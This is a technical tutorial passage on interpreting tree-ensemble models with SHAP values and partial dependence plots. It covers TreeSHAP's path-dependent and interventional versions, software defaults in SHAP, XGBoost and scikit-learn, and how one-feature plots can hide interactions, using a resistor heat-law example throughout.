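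A SHAP value measures how far a feature's contribution is from its average, so its sign does not show whether raising the feature would raise or lower the prediction. That depends on the slope of the curve. In this example, the SHAP value at x1 = 0.5 is −0.083, but raising x1 raises the prediction. At x1 = −0.9 the value is +0.477, but raising x1 towards zero lowers the prediction. The SHAP value is most negative at x1 = 0, where the slope is zero.

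The points where the curve crosses zero have no physical meaning either. Here they are at ±0.58 amperes, where x1² equals its mean of 1/3, but other background data would move them. The table gives the SHAP value of x1 for three sets of background currents, assuming the model computes the square law exactly over all of them.

| Background currents | At x1 = 0 | At x1 = 0.5 | At x1 = 1 | Crosses zero at |
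|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | −0.083 | 0.167 | 0.917 | 0.29 |
| −1 to 1 | −0.333 | −0.083 | 0.667 | ±0.58 |
| −2 to 2 | −1.333 | −1.083 | −0.333 | ±1.15 |

A current of 1 ampere contributes +0.917 watts against the first background and −0.333 watts against the last, although the model and its prediction are the same. The differences between SHAP values along each line don't depend on the background, so the engineer should either compare those differences with the square law, as with partial dependence, or shift the expected parabola down by the background mean of x1² before comparing the values themselves.

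The comparison should cover height as well as shape. For the tree with four equal leaves, the SHAP values are 0.25 in the outer leaves and −0.25 in the inner ones. At 1 ampere, an exact square law would give 0.667 instead of 0.25. The SHAP value is correct for this tree, and the difference arises because the tree has learned the law badly.

Many analyses condense SHAP values into a bar chart, in which the length of each bar is a feature's average absolute SHAP value. That average is 0.5 for x2 and about 0.26 for x1. The average for x1 would also be about 0.26 if the model had learned the parabola upside down, and 0.25 if it had learned the V-shaped function |x1| or the straight line 0.5·x1. A bar chart can therefore show that the model uses the current, and roughly how much, but not the shape of the relationship. The summary plots in the 2018 paper keep more of the shape, because they show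 every row's SHAP value and use colour for the feature's value. High and low currents would both appear on the positive side, but the colours would not be enough to tell a parabola from a V.

A model's prediction can fall when a feature increases, even if the SHAP dependence plot for that feature slopes upward. The plot shows only that feature's SHAP values, but changing the feature can also change the SHAP values of the others, and the prediction depends on the sum of them all. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. The patient is 43 and has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age. In the dependence plot, the values rise with age and are around zero at 53, so the doctor concludes that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older.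 Günther and colleagues show a case in which this conclusion is false. Among a patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data, the SHAP values for age rise with age, but when they increase that patient's age and keep everything else fixed, the model's prediction falls.

A two-feature formula shows how this can happen. Let f = (3 − 4·x2)·x1, with both features again independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The SHAP values are then (3 − 2·x2)·x1 for x1 and −2·x1·x2 for x2. Since 3 − 2·x2 is never below 1, the SHAP value of x1 rises with x1 at every possible x2. The prediction, however, falls as x1 rises whenever x2 is above 0.75, which happens in one row in eight. At x2 = 1, raising x1 by 0.1 raises the SHAP value of x1 by 0.1 but lowers that of x2 by 0.2, so the prediction drops by 0.1. The Shapley formula splits the interaction equally between the two features, so each feature's dependence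 plot shows only half of it.

Günther and colleagues propose a direct test. For every row in a neighbourhood, they vary the feature, recompute the prediction, and draw the largest and smallest changes as two lines around the SHAP points. These lines are in effect the outer edges of a bundle of ICE curves. The slope of the dependence plot is a fair guide to how predictions in that neighbourhood respond to the feature when the lines lie close together, but not when they are far apart. The test requires extra predictions, but an analyst who has the model can make them with little computation.

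### When SHAP and partial dependence give the same curve

These problems with slopes don't arise if the model is additive in the plotted feature. In *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model*, Michael Mayer proves that the two plots then differ only by a vertical shift. His proof considers a boosted model one tree at a time.

1. If the training settings keep x1 additive, each tree either splits on x1 alone or never splits on x1.
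2. In a tree that never splits on x1, changing x1 has no effect. The partial dependence on x1 is flat, and by the dummy property every SHAP value of x1 is zero. The two differ by a constant.
3. In a tree that splits only on x1, every other feature has a SHAP value of zero. By local accuracy, the SHAP value of x1 is the tree's prediction minus a constant. The partial dependence is the tree's prediction itself, because averaging over the other features changes nothing. Again the two differ by a constant.
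4. The SHAP values of the whole model are the sums of those of its trees, and so is its partial dependence. Adding up the trees therefore adds up the constants, and the difference is the same for every row.

The result holds for both versions of TreeSHAP, for any choice of background rows used to compute the partial dependence, and regardless of how strongly the features depend on one another. Two rows with the same x1 get the same SHAP value for x1, and the plot can be read as the effect of changing x1 with everything else fixed.

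Mayer illustrates this with 82,017 synthetic insurance claims by injured workers. Two XGBoost models predict the final cost of a claim from ten features, including the initial cost estimate, the worker's age and weekly pay, and the date of the accident. The first model has 484 trees with one split each, so it is additive in every feature. The second has 202 trees of depth two. Its settings keep the date and the worker's sex in trees of their own and allow the other eight features to interact. On a sample of 1,000 training rows, the SHAP dependence plots of the first model are parallel to its partial dependence plots for the features shown. For the second model, the plots are parallel only for date and sex, while the SHAP values of the other features scatter.

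Both models predict the logarithm of the expected cost, and the plots match on that scale. In the first model, being female raises the logarithm by about 0.32, which multiplies the expected cost by about 1.4. An engineer who trained a model to predict the logarithm of heat would have to look for a different curve. If heat is resistance times current squared, its logarithm is the logarithm of the resistance plus 2·log|x1|, where x1 is the current. The effects of resistance and current are then additive, but the expected plot for current has a sharp downward spike at zero instead of the parabola's rounded bottom.

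Suppose a report on the resistor model shows a partial dependence plot and a SHAP dependence plot for a current that the model treats additively, and both are parabolas. The second parabola follows from the first by arithmetic, so together they are only one piece of evidence about the learned function. Drawing both can still catch programming errors. Mayer's script computes partial dependence by changing the data and rerunning the model, but takes the SHAP values from XGBoost's own routine, so the match confirms that both calculations work. If the curves for an additive feature have different shapes, the cause is probably a mistake, such as plotting one in log-odds and the other in probabilities.

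Much of this overlap remains even when the feature interacts with others. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2013 paper shows that, if the features are independent, the average SHAP value over all rows with a given x1 equals the partial dependence at that x1 minus the average prediction. For the function (3 − 4·x2)·x1, the partial dependence and the average SHAP value both follow the line 3·x1, and the SHAP plot adds only the spread of the points around it.

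## How TreeSHAP computes SHAP values and why its two versions can disagree

The square law with two features had only four sets of known features, but a model with 30 features has about a billion. TreeSHAP can still compute the SHAP values of such a model in a fraction of a second. It has two versions, which use different value functions, and a software default often determines which one runs. Verifying the first premise of the check, that the plotted numbers are the quantity they are said to be, therefore requires knowing which version produced them.

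### One walk for all the sets

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, the 2018 paper that introduced TreeSHAP, first describes a slow method that computes v for one set at a time by walking down each tree. At a split on a known feature, the method follows the branch that the row takes. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that took it. The weighted average of the leaves it reaches is v for that set. The model already stores how many training rows passed through each node, so the method needs no data. But it repeats the walk for every set, so its running time grows as T × L × 2^M for T trees with up to L leaves each and M features.

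TreeSHAP produces the same numbers in a single pass down each tree, because a leaf's contribution to v depends only on the features that the tree splits on along the path to that leaf. In a tree of depth six, that is at most six features, even if the data have 100 columns. On the way down, the algorithm tracks the proportion of all possible feature sets that would lead into each branch, with a separate total for each set size because Shapley weights depend on size. If a path splits on the same feature twice, the algorithm replaces that feature's earlier entry with a combined one. At the leaf, it removes each feature in turn to calculate how much of the leaf's prediction to attribute to that feature.

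The running time now grows as T × L × D², where D is the depth of the trees. The 2018 paper reports that explaining an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features takes 0.08 seconds.

This is the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP. In 2020, Lundberg and colleagues also described an interventional version, which compares each row with a set of background rows instead of using the stored counts.

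### A tree small enough to trace

SHAP's documentation illustrates the calculation with a tree that predicts 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The training rows are spread evenly over the four combinations. The tree splits on x1 first. Half the rows have x1 = 0 and go straight to a leaf that predicts 0. The other half go on to a split on x2, and half of those reach the leaf that predicts 1. For the row (1, 1), the path-dependent version computes v as follows:

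| Known features | What happens at the two splits | v |
|---|---|---|
| none | weight 1/2 at x1, weight 1/2 at x2 | 0.25 |
| x1 | follow x1, weight 1/2 at x2 | 0.5 |
| x2 | weight 1/2 at x1, follow x2 | 0.5 |
| both | follow both | 1 |

Knowing x1 raises v by 0.25 if x1 comes first and by 0.5 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.375. The same holds for x2. The two SHAP values and the base value of 0.25 add up to the prediction of 1. In the row (0, 0), the prediction is 0 and each feature has a SHAP value of −0.125.

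The interventional version sends the row being explained and one background row down the tree together. Where both rows would take the same branch, the algorithm follows it. Where they would take different branches, the path depends on whether the feature is known, so the algorithm explores both and records which row each branch belongs to. At each leaf, it has a list of a features that must be known and b features that must be unknown for the prediction to come from that leaf. If features become known one at a time in a random order, the prediction comes from that leaf after the last of the a features becomes known and before the first of the b features does. Each of the a features therefore receives the leaf's prediction times (a − 1)!·b!/(a + b)!, and each of the b features loses the prediction times a!·(b − 1)!/(a + b)!. The algorithm then averages the results over all background rows.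 *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) sets out to give the first complete proof that the method works.

In the small tree, the row (1, 1) differs from the background row (0, 0) in both features. The prediction rises to 1 only when both are known, so they share the increase equally. The row differs from (0, 1) only in x1, so x1 gets the whole increase. The table also shows how common each background row is in two datasets. In the correlated dataset, the two features agree in 80% of rows, although each feature is still 1 in half of all rows.

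| Background row | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 | Share of rows, balanced | Share of rows, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

In the balanced data, the average credit to x1 is (0.5 + 1)/4 = 0.375, the same as in the path-dependent version. In the correlated data, it is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.30, and x2 also gets 0.30. These two values and the new base value of 0.4 again add up to 1.

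### The same predictions with different SHAP values

Now suppose the tree has 100 training rows from the correlated data, and run the path-dependent version. Fifty rows pass the split on x1, and 40 of them have x2 = 1, so the weight at the lower split is 0.8. A second tree could split on x2 first and on x1 below it. It would make the same prediction for every possible input. For the row (1, 1), the calculations are:

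| | Path-dependent, x1 split first | Path-dependent, x2 split first | Interventional, either tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| v, none known | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| v, x1 known | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v, x2 known | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| v, both known | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP value of x1 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| SHAP value of x2 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The path-dependent version gives whichever feature is at the top, x1 or x2, three times as much credit as the other. The learned function doesn't justify this difference, because both trees compute the same function, which treats the two features alike. The interventional values are the same for both trees because they depend only on the predictions.

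The cause is that the branch weights reflect the correlation between x1 and x2 only when the feature higher in the tree is known. In the tree with x1 at the top, the counts at the lower split include only rows with x1 = 1, so the weight of 0.8 reflects the correlation when x1 is known and x2 is not. When x2 is known and x1 is not, the weight at the top is the overall share of rows with x1 = 1, which is 0.5 whatever x2 is. The 2018 paper presents these calculations as estimates of the conditional value function, but that function would give 0.8 in both cases, and the interventional one gives 0.5 in both. The path-dependent version matches the conditional function when only x1 is known and the interventional function when only x2 is known.

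SHAP's usual sanity check does not detect this because it only verifies that a row's SHAP values and the base value add up to the model's output. All three columns pass, since 0.45 + 0.15 and 0.30 + 0.30 both equal 0.60.

### What branch weights do to a parabola

The resistor model shows how this affects a curve. Suppose the current x1 is −1, 0 or 1 ampere, equally often. The component beside the resistor contributes x2, which is always 0.5 watts above or below its average. x2 is above average in 90% of the rows where x1 is 1, 50% of those where x1 is 0, and 10% of those where x1 is −1. The target is x1² + x2, with no noise.

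The best first split on x1 removes 0.269 of the variance, against 0.25 for a split on x2, so the greedy algorithm starts with x1. It separates all three currents before it splits on x2, and ends with six leaves that reproduce the target exactly. A tree that split on x2 first could reproduce it exactly too. The path-dependent SHAP values of the current in these two trees, and the interventional ones, are:

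| | −1 A | 0 A | 1 A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, x1 split first | 0.13 | −0.67 | 0.53 |
| Path-dependent, x2 split first | 0.33 | −0.67 | 0.33 |
| Interventional, either tree | 0.33 | −0.67 | 0.33 |

The heat should rise by 1 watt when the current goes from 0 to 1 ampere in either direction. In the tree that the greedy algorithm grows, the path-dependent values rise by 1.2 watts towards positive currents and by 0.8 watts towards negative ones, because half of the correlated background heat is attributed to the current. An engineer would conclude that the model had learned an asymmetric law, although it has learned the right one perfectly. All rows with the same current also have the same SHAP value, so there is no scatter to suggest that x2 is involved.

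The effect could also hide a fault. If the learned function were lopsided in the opposite direction, with −0.2·x1 added to the square law, the leak could cancel that term and leave a symmetrical parabola on the plot.

Both problems occur only when a tree splits on both the current and a feature correlated with it. If the training settings prevent trees that split on the current from using any other feature, Mayer's proof in the last section applies, and both versions give the same curve up to a vertical shift. If the features are independent, the two versions also agree, apart from chance variation in the counts. In an ensemble of deep trees with correlated features, some trees split on the current near the top and others near the bottom, so the size of the leak depends on training details that don't affect the predictions.

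Partial dependence can have the same problem when it is computed with Friedman's faster method for trees, which walks down each tree once for every grid point and weights the branches of the other features by their training counts. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2025) points out that path-dependent TreeSHAP uses the same weights. On the greedy resistor tree, Friedman's faster method gives 0.6, 0 and 1.4 watts for the three currents, while averaging over the rows gives 1, 0 and 1. The distortion is half as large in the SHAP values, because the Shapley formula averages two calculations and only the one in which the current comes first is distorted.

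A fast PD plot and a path-dependent SHAP plot can therefore show the same lopsided shape that the model does not have. To detect this, the engineer has to compare either plot with one computed from actual background rows.

### How large the error is in practice

Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues prove that the path-dependent version can give different SHAP values for trees with identical predictions, and that unlimited data would not correct the error. Their proof uses two four-leaf trees and 2,500 rows of data. Both trees predict 10 when the two features are both low or both high, and −5 otherwise. For a row where both are low, the path-dependent SHAP value of x1 is 4.25 in one tree and −1.25 in the other, because the trees are laid out differently. The interventional value is 1.5 in both.

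The FastPD algorithm makes exact averages over many background rows practical. It first sends all the background rows down each tree. For each set of features on the path to a leaf, it lists the rows that would reach that leaf if the tree ignored its splits on those features. To explain a row, it then looks up the number of rows in the relevant lists. Its running time depends on the sum of the number of background rows and the number of explained rows, while that of standard interventional TreeSHAP depends on their product. The number of lists at a leaf doubles with each additional feature on its path, so the method suits trees of moderate depth.

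Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues timed the methods on an XGBoost model with 20 trees of depth five and seven features. With 1,000 explained rows and 1,000 background rows, the SHAP package's interventional version took about 5 seconds, and with 8,000 of each it took nearly 5 minutes. FastPD took 0.2 and 1.3 seconds, respectively. The path-dependent version took less than 0.1 seconds in both cases, which explains much of its popularity.

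One simulation measured the errors on XGBoost models trained on 500 or 5,000 rows. The data came from the function x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2 with added noise, and the two features were normally distributed with a correlation of only 0.3. It compared the estimates with the trained model's own SHAP values, so flaws in the training did not count as errors. Over 100 repetitions, the path-dependent version's error did not shrink as the number of rows increased, while FastPD's error fell substantially as it used more background rows. In further simulations with eight features, the path-dependent version did noticeably worse at a correlation of 0.7. Even with uncorrelated features, it was less accurate than FastPD, because the counts deep in a tree come from the few rows that took the same path.

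In the simulated function, the main effect of x1, the part that depends on x1 alone, is a straight line. The curve produced with Friedman's branch weights departed from the model's own main effect outside the centre of the data. With FastPD and 100 background rows, the curve had a slightly wrong slope. A bend near the ends of the range could therefore come from the plotting method as well as from the flattening that boosted trees produce in the tails.

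Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues trained XGBoost models on 96 real benchmark datasets and divided each model into main effects and interactions. They measured the importance of each part by its average absolute value, using FastPD with the full background data as the reference. They compared the parts that at least one method ranked in its top five.

| Method | Datasets with differences above 30% |
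|---|---|
| Friedman's branch weights | 33 of 96 |
| FastPD, 50 background rows | 18 of 96 |
| FastPD, 100 background rows | 9 of 96 |

These numbers measure errors in the size of effects, and a curve can have the right shape at the wrong scale. They also come from the branch-weight version of partial dependence, not from TreeSHAP itself, although both use the same weights. Still, an error of more than 30% in a third of the datasets is too large when comparing a model with a law that predicts the height of a curve as well as its shape. On data about adult incomes, the choice of method also changed the interpretation. With FastPD, being in the prime working years slightly raised the predicted chance of a high income for husbands and had almost no effect, or a slightly negative one, for wives. With branch weights, this interaction was zero for both.

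The last two rows of the table show that real background rows are not enough if there are too few of them. For an additive function, a small sample only shifts the curve up or down. But suppose heat is x2·x1², where x1 is the current and x2 is an independent resistance with a mean of 2 ohms and a standard deviation of 1 ohm. In a random sample of 100 rows, the average resistance will typically be off by 0.1 ohms, which makes the partial dependence curve about 5% too steep or too shallow. For a 2-ohm resistor, the error in the steepness of the interventional SHAP values is about half that, because half of the steepness comes from the row's own resistance. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues suggest computing the curve with 100 background rows and again with 200 to see whether it changes.

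### Faster algorithms in 2026

Several algorithms published in 2026 replace the bookkeeping of set sizes with an integral. Imagine that each feature becomes known at a random moment between 0 and 1. If x1 arrives at time t, every other feature has already arrived with probability t. In the correlated AND tree with x1 at the top, the weight at the split on x2 is 1 if x2 is known and 0.8 if it is not, which averages to 0.8 + 0.2t. The arrival of x1 raises the weight at its own split from 0.5 to 1. The SHAP value of x1 is therefore

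φ1 = ∫ from 0 to 1 of (1 − 0.5) × (0.8 + 0.2t) dt = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45,

the same value as before. With more features on the path, the integrand is a polynomial of higher degree. Gaussian quadrature, a standard numerical method, computes such integrals from the polynomial's values at a few fixed points.

Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, apply this to the path-dependent version. In practice, eight points are enough to reach the limits of computer arithmetic. On 12 XGBoost models, their method ran 1.06 to 10.6 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor. It also remained accurate on very deep trees, whereas rounding errors in TreeSHAP began to build up beyond depth 32. But it computes the same quantity as TreeSHAP, so it would give the same lopsided parabola on the resistor tree, and Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge that equivalent trees can still get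 different explanations.

*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of integral for interventional values, with a separate calculation for each background row. It can guarantee in advance that the numerical error stays below a limit the user chooses, but the guarantee does not cover the error from having too few background rows.

Documentation often describes these methods as "exact", meaning that they calculate SHAP values for a given value function without approximation. Path-dependent values can be exact in this sense and still differ from the interventional values for the same model.

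### What the software does by default

Since release 0.47, the SHAP package's *TreeExplainer* has used "auto" as its default setting. According to SHAP, this setting uses the interventional version if the user supplies a background dataset and the path-dependent version otherwise. Two scripts that differ only in whether they pass the training data to the explainer can therefore produce different curves for the same model. Only the interventional version can compute SHAP values on the probability scale.

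| Software | Default method | Where the averages come from |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP *TreeExplainer*, no background data | path-dependent | training counts in the trees |
| SHAP *TreeExplainer*, with background data | interventional | at most 100 background rows |
| XGBoost's own SHAP values | path-dependent | training counts in the trees |
| LightGBM's own SHAP values | path-dependent | training counts in the trees |
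| shapiq *TreeExplainer* | path-dependent | training counts in the trees |
| scikit-learn PD for boosted trees, averages only | branch weights | training counts in the trees |
| scikit-learn PD with ICE curves | averaging over rows | all rows supplied |

The limit of 100 rows is easy to overlook. If the user passes a larger table, SHAP randomly samples 100 rows from it unless the user raises the setting *max_samples*. The documentation of *TreeExplainer* recommends between 100 and 1,000 rows. According to SHAP's *Release notes*, version 0.52 (May 2026) added an informational log message when this sampling happens, but Python normally hides such messages unless the user changes the logging level.

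In XGBoost, the option *pred_contribs* returns SHAP values directly. According to XGBoost's documentation page *Prediction*, this option now uses Quadrature-TreeSHAP, which replaced the older algorithm in the release *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)*. Wettenstein and colleagues explain that *TreeExplainer* calls the same routine when it has no background data and the model comes from XGBoost. Comparing the two outputs then cannot verify either one, because the same code produced both. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues state that LightGBM's built-in SHAP values are also path-dependent. shapiq, a package that also computes interactions, requires a reference dataset for its interventional mode.

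Scikit-learn switches from the fast method to the slow one when the user requests ICE curves, which can change the shape of a partial dependence plot as well as its scale. The fast method uses the supplied data only to set the grid and takes its branch weights from the training counts, while the slow one averages over the supplied rows. If the average curve for a boosted regression model changes shape when the engineer adds ICE curves, correlated features and branch weights are the likely reason. Setting the method to "brute" gives the row average without ICE curves.

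SHAP also has an *approximate* option, which considers the features only in the order they appear on the path. In the balanced AND tree with x1 at the top, it gives x1 a value of 0.25 and x2 0.5, whereas the Shapley formula gives both 0.375. The documentation warns that this option places too much weight on lower splits, so it is unsuitable for comparing a curve with a law.

For the resistor, the engineer can address these problems by passing several hundred background rows to *TreeExplainer*, raising the row limit, selecting the interventional version explicitly, and repeating the calculation with a different sample. Running the path-dependent version as well takes almost no extra computation. If the two versions produce curves with different shapes, the trees combine the current with features correlated with it, and the interventional curve averages over pairs of values that may be rare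 or impossible.

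## Interactions that one-feature plots hide

The curve is an average, so individual predictions may respond to the feature quite differently. This is true even if the engineer has supplied enough background rows, chosen the interventional version and confirmed that all the features are independent. Those steps make the plotted values correct and keep impossible rows out of the averages. But the check's second premise is that the curve also describes individual predictions, and that fails when the model contains strong interactions.

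### Main effects and interactions

Any function of two features can be written as a constant, a main effect for each feature and an interaction:

f(x1, x2) = f0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + f12(x1, x2).

Additional features add main effects, pairwise interactions, and interactions among three or more features. The equation alone does not determine the parts, because moving a term from f12 to f1 leaves the sum unchanged. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2022) uses partial dependence to determine them. The constant f0 is the average prediction, and the main effect f1 is the partial dependence on x1 minus f0. The interaction f12 is the joint partial dependence on x1 and x2 minus the constant and both main effects. If the features are independent, every part except f0 averages to zero over each of its features.

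By this definition, a PD plot for x1 shows f0 + f1 and leaves out every interaction. Hiabu and colleagues show that the interventional SHAP value of x1 includes a share of each:

φ1 = f1 + 1/2 × (pairwise interactions with x1) + 1/3 × (three-way interactions with x1) + … + 1/p × (the interaction of all p features).

SHAP splits an interaction equally among its features, whether there are two or more, because the interaction changes the value function only when all its features are known, and each feature is equally likely to be the last to become known.

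Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues give a small numerical example. The model predicts 12 for one row, and its average prediction is 5. The partial dependence is 10 at the row's value of x1 and 3 at its value of x2. Subtracting the average gives main effects of 5 and −2, so the interaction is 12 − 5 − 5 + 2 = 4. SHAP splits the interaction equally between the two features, which makes their SHAP values 7 and 0. The value for x2 is 0 because its main effect of −2 and its +2 share of the interaction cancel, but an unused feature would also have a value of 0.

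Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) point out in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that nobody can tell from a single SHAP value whether it comes from a main effect or from complex interactions. Hiabu and colleagues illustrate the danger with the function x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2. If the features are independent and average zero, the SHAP value of x1 is x1 + x1·x2, which is zero in every row with x2 = −1. Yet the prediction in those rows is −1 − x1, so it falls by 1 whenever x1 rises by 1.

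### A flat curve for a feature that matters

Suppose a factory makes resistors that can deviate from their nominal resistance by up to 1 ohm. Let x1 be the current, x2 the deviation in ohms, and the target the difference in heat between a given resistor and a nominal one. The intended function is x1²·x2, and both features are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1.

At any current, the deviations average zero, so the partial dependence on x1 is flat at zero. The partial dependence on x2 is x2/3, because x1² averages 1/3. Subtracting this main effect from the function leaves the interaction, x2·(x1² − 1/3), and the SHAP value of x1 is half of it:

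φ1 = x2·(x1² − 1/3)/2.

An engineer who saw only the PD plot would conclude that the model ignores the current, although the model has learned the law perfectly. The SHAP dependence plot shows that the current matters, because the points spread between −1/6 and 1/6 at zero current, coincide at ±0.58 amperes and spread between −1/3 and 1/3 at the ends of the range. But for a resistor 1 ohm above nominal, the current's SHAP value rises by only half a watt between 0 and 1 ampere, while the prediction rises by 1 watt.

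### A parabola that no row follows

An interaction can also make a wrong model pass the check. Suppose the engineer believes that the current always flows through a 1-ohm resistor, so that the heat is x1². In fact, a relay (a switch controlled by the voltage x2) sends the current through a 2-ohm resistor when x2 is positive and through a bypass that gives off almost no heat otherwise. The true function is 2·x1² when x2 is positive and 0 otherwise. A tree ensemble can learn this easily, since a first split at x2 = 0 removes 38% of the variance.

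With x2 positive in half the rows, the partial dependence on x1 is exactly x1². The plot matches the intended function in shape and height, but the model's predictions don't follow that curve for any individual row.

| | x2 positive | x2 zero or negative |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 2·x1² | 0 |
| Partial dependence on x1 | x1² | x1² |
| Main effect of x1 | x1² − 1/3 | x1² − 1/3 |
| Interaction | x1² − 1/3 | −(x1² − 1/3) |
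| SHAP value of x1 | 1.5·(x1² − 1/3) | 0.5·(x1² − 1/3) |

The SHAP dependence plot shows two parabolas instead of one, so the engineer can see that something besides the current matters. But the parabolas have coefficients of 1.5 and 0.5, while the model's predictions have coefficients of 2 and 0. When the current takes the bypass, the SHAP values still form a parabola, even though changing the current has no effect on the prediction. For a bypass row at 1 ampere, the SHAP values are +1/3 for the current and −2/3 for the control voltage, which together lower the average prediction of 1/3 to 0.

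If all of the current's interactions are pairwise, the engineer can correct for the halving. With independent features, the average SHAP value at each current is the main effect, and each point's distance from that average is half the interaction. Doubling these distances turns the coefficients 1.5 and 0.5 into the correct 2 and 0.

### ICE curves and coloured SHAP plots

ICE curves don't need this correction. In the relay example, half the curves are the parabola 2·x1² and half are flat. For the factory's resistors, they are parabolas of different steepness, some upside down. Computing each row's rise between 0 and 1 ampere makes the comparison numerical. For the relay, the rise is 2 watts in half the rows and 0 watts in the other half, but the engineer expected 1 watt in every row.

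However, *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) points out that ICE curves do not show which other feature causes the differences. The engineer can colour each curve by a second feature and look for groups. The same method works for SHAP dependence plots. Colouring the relay's SHAP values by control voltage puts one colour on each parabola, while colouring them by an unrelated feature mixes the colours on both. With 30 features, there are 29 candidates to try, one at a time. If the response depends on several features at once, colouring by any one of them may not produce a clear pattern.

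An analyst can also plot the slopes of ICE curves and measure how much they vary at each value of the feature. This shows where the interaction is strong. A tree ensemble's curves need smoothing first because they are step functions, with zero slope except at the jumps.

### SHAP interaction values

SHAP interaction values separate an interaction from the main effects for each row of data. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* arranges them in a table with one row and one column per feature. The interaction between x1 and x2 is how much more x1 changes the value function when x2 is known than when it is not, averaged over all sets of the other features. This value is split equally between the two cells for that pair. The diagonal cell for x1 contains what the paper calls its main effect, which is its SHAP value minus its interactions with all the other features.

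SHAP's *Basic SHAP Interaction Value Example in XGBoost* uses independent features that are each approximately −0.5 or 0.5. The target is 2·x1 − 3·x2 + 2·x2·x3, and a single tree reproduces it almost exactly. In the first row of the data, all three features are 0.5, and the entries are:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | −1.5 | 0.25 |
| x3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Adding up each row gives SHAP values of 1, −1.25 and 0.25. The third feature has no main effect, so its entire SHAP value comes from the interaction. Its dependence plot has points near +0.25 and −0.25 at both of its values. The notebook correctly attributes this vertical spread to an interaction but names the wrong partner, a mistake that reading the table would have prevented. The code multiplies x2 by x3, but the text names the fourth feature, which the tree never uses.

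For the relay, the diagonal entry for the current is x1² − 1/3, and the two off-diagonal entries add up to ±(x1² − 1/3). Adding all three gives the correct coefficients of 2 and 0.

Three-way interactions complicate this. Suppose the current, x1, flows through a 4-ohm resistor only when two independent control voltages, x2 and x3, are both positive, and otherwise takes the bypass. Each voltage is positive in half the rows, so both are positive in a quarter of them, and the partial dependence on the current is again x1². The table lists each method's coefficient of x1².

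| Control voltages | Prediction | SHAP value | SHAP value, distance from average doubled | SHAP interaction values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both positive | 4 | 2.33 | 3.67 | 3.83 |
| only one positive | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| neither positive | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.17 |

The last column adds the current's diagonal entry to all the entries for pairs that include the current. The result is close but not exact, because a table of pairs has no place for a three-way interaction. Part of that interaction goes to the pairs, and a sixth of it, with the sign reversed, goes to the diagonal. The current's supposed main effect therefore has a coefficient of 0.83 in some rows and 1.17 in others, although the true main effect is the same in every row.

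SHAP interaction values also take longer to compute than ordinary SHAP values, because the algorithm repeats the TreeSHAP calculation for each feature. With 100 features, they take about 100 times as long.

The engineer can also calculate every part of the decomposition. This is practical for some tree ensembles, because only features that appear in the same tree can interact. Hiabu and colleagues consider a model with two trees, one splitting on two features and the other on three different ones. Treating the model as a single function of five features requires 31 averages, but treating each tree separately requires 10. Their software does this for XGBoost, and FastPD can also estimate all the parts. The engineer can then plot the main effect of the current as a curve and each pairwise interaction as a surface.

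High-order interactions take much more data to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on checkerboard functions that each consist of a single interaction. With enough background samples, they could estimate a three-way interaction precisely. They could also reliably detect a seven-way interaction, but measuring it precisely would have taken an impractical number of samples. With too few samples, the estimates also showed lower-order effects that the function did not contain.

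### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, proposed summarising the strength of an interaction in a single number, the H-statistic. It compares the joint partial dependence on two features with the sum of their separate curves, after shifting all three to average zero over the data:

H² = sum over rows of [PD(x1, x2) − PD(x1) − PD(x2)]² / sum over rows of PD(x1, x2)².

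H² is zero if x1 and x2 do not interact. It is 0.31 for the relay and 0.44 for the factory's resistors, so the engineer would see signs of an interaction in both cases. Another version measures how strongly one feature interacts with all the others together, which makes it a useful first test when the engineer doesn't know which other feature is involved.

The main drawback of H² is that it also depends on main effects. Adding 3·x2 to the relay function leaves the interaction and the partial dependence on the current unchanged, and still no row follows the plotted parabola. But the new term increases the denominator, so H² falls from 0.31 to 0.02. Herbinger and colleagues prove this dependence in general. In one of their simulations, x2 interacted twice as strongly with x1 as with x3, but the main effects were so small that H was close to 1 for both pairs.

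Small denominators can also produce false alarms. In *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018) trained a boosted model on simulated data in which x1 and x2 interact. The H-statistic missed this pair and ranked two pairs of irrelevant features highest, probably because irrelevant features have almost no joint effect, so small accidental interactions can make up most of it. When only influential interactions matter, Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variance of all the model's predictions instead.

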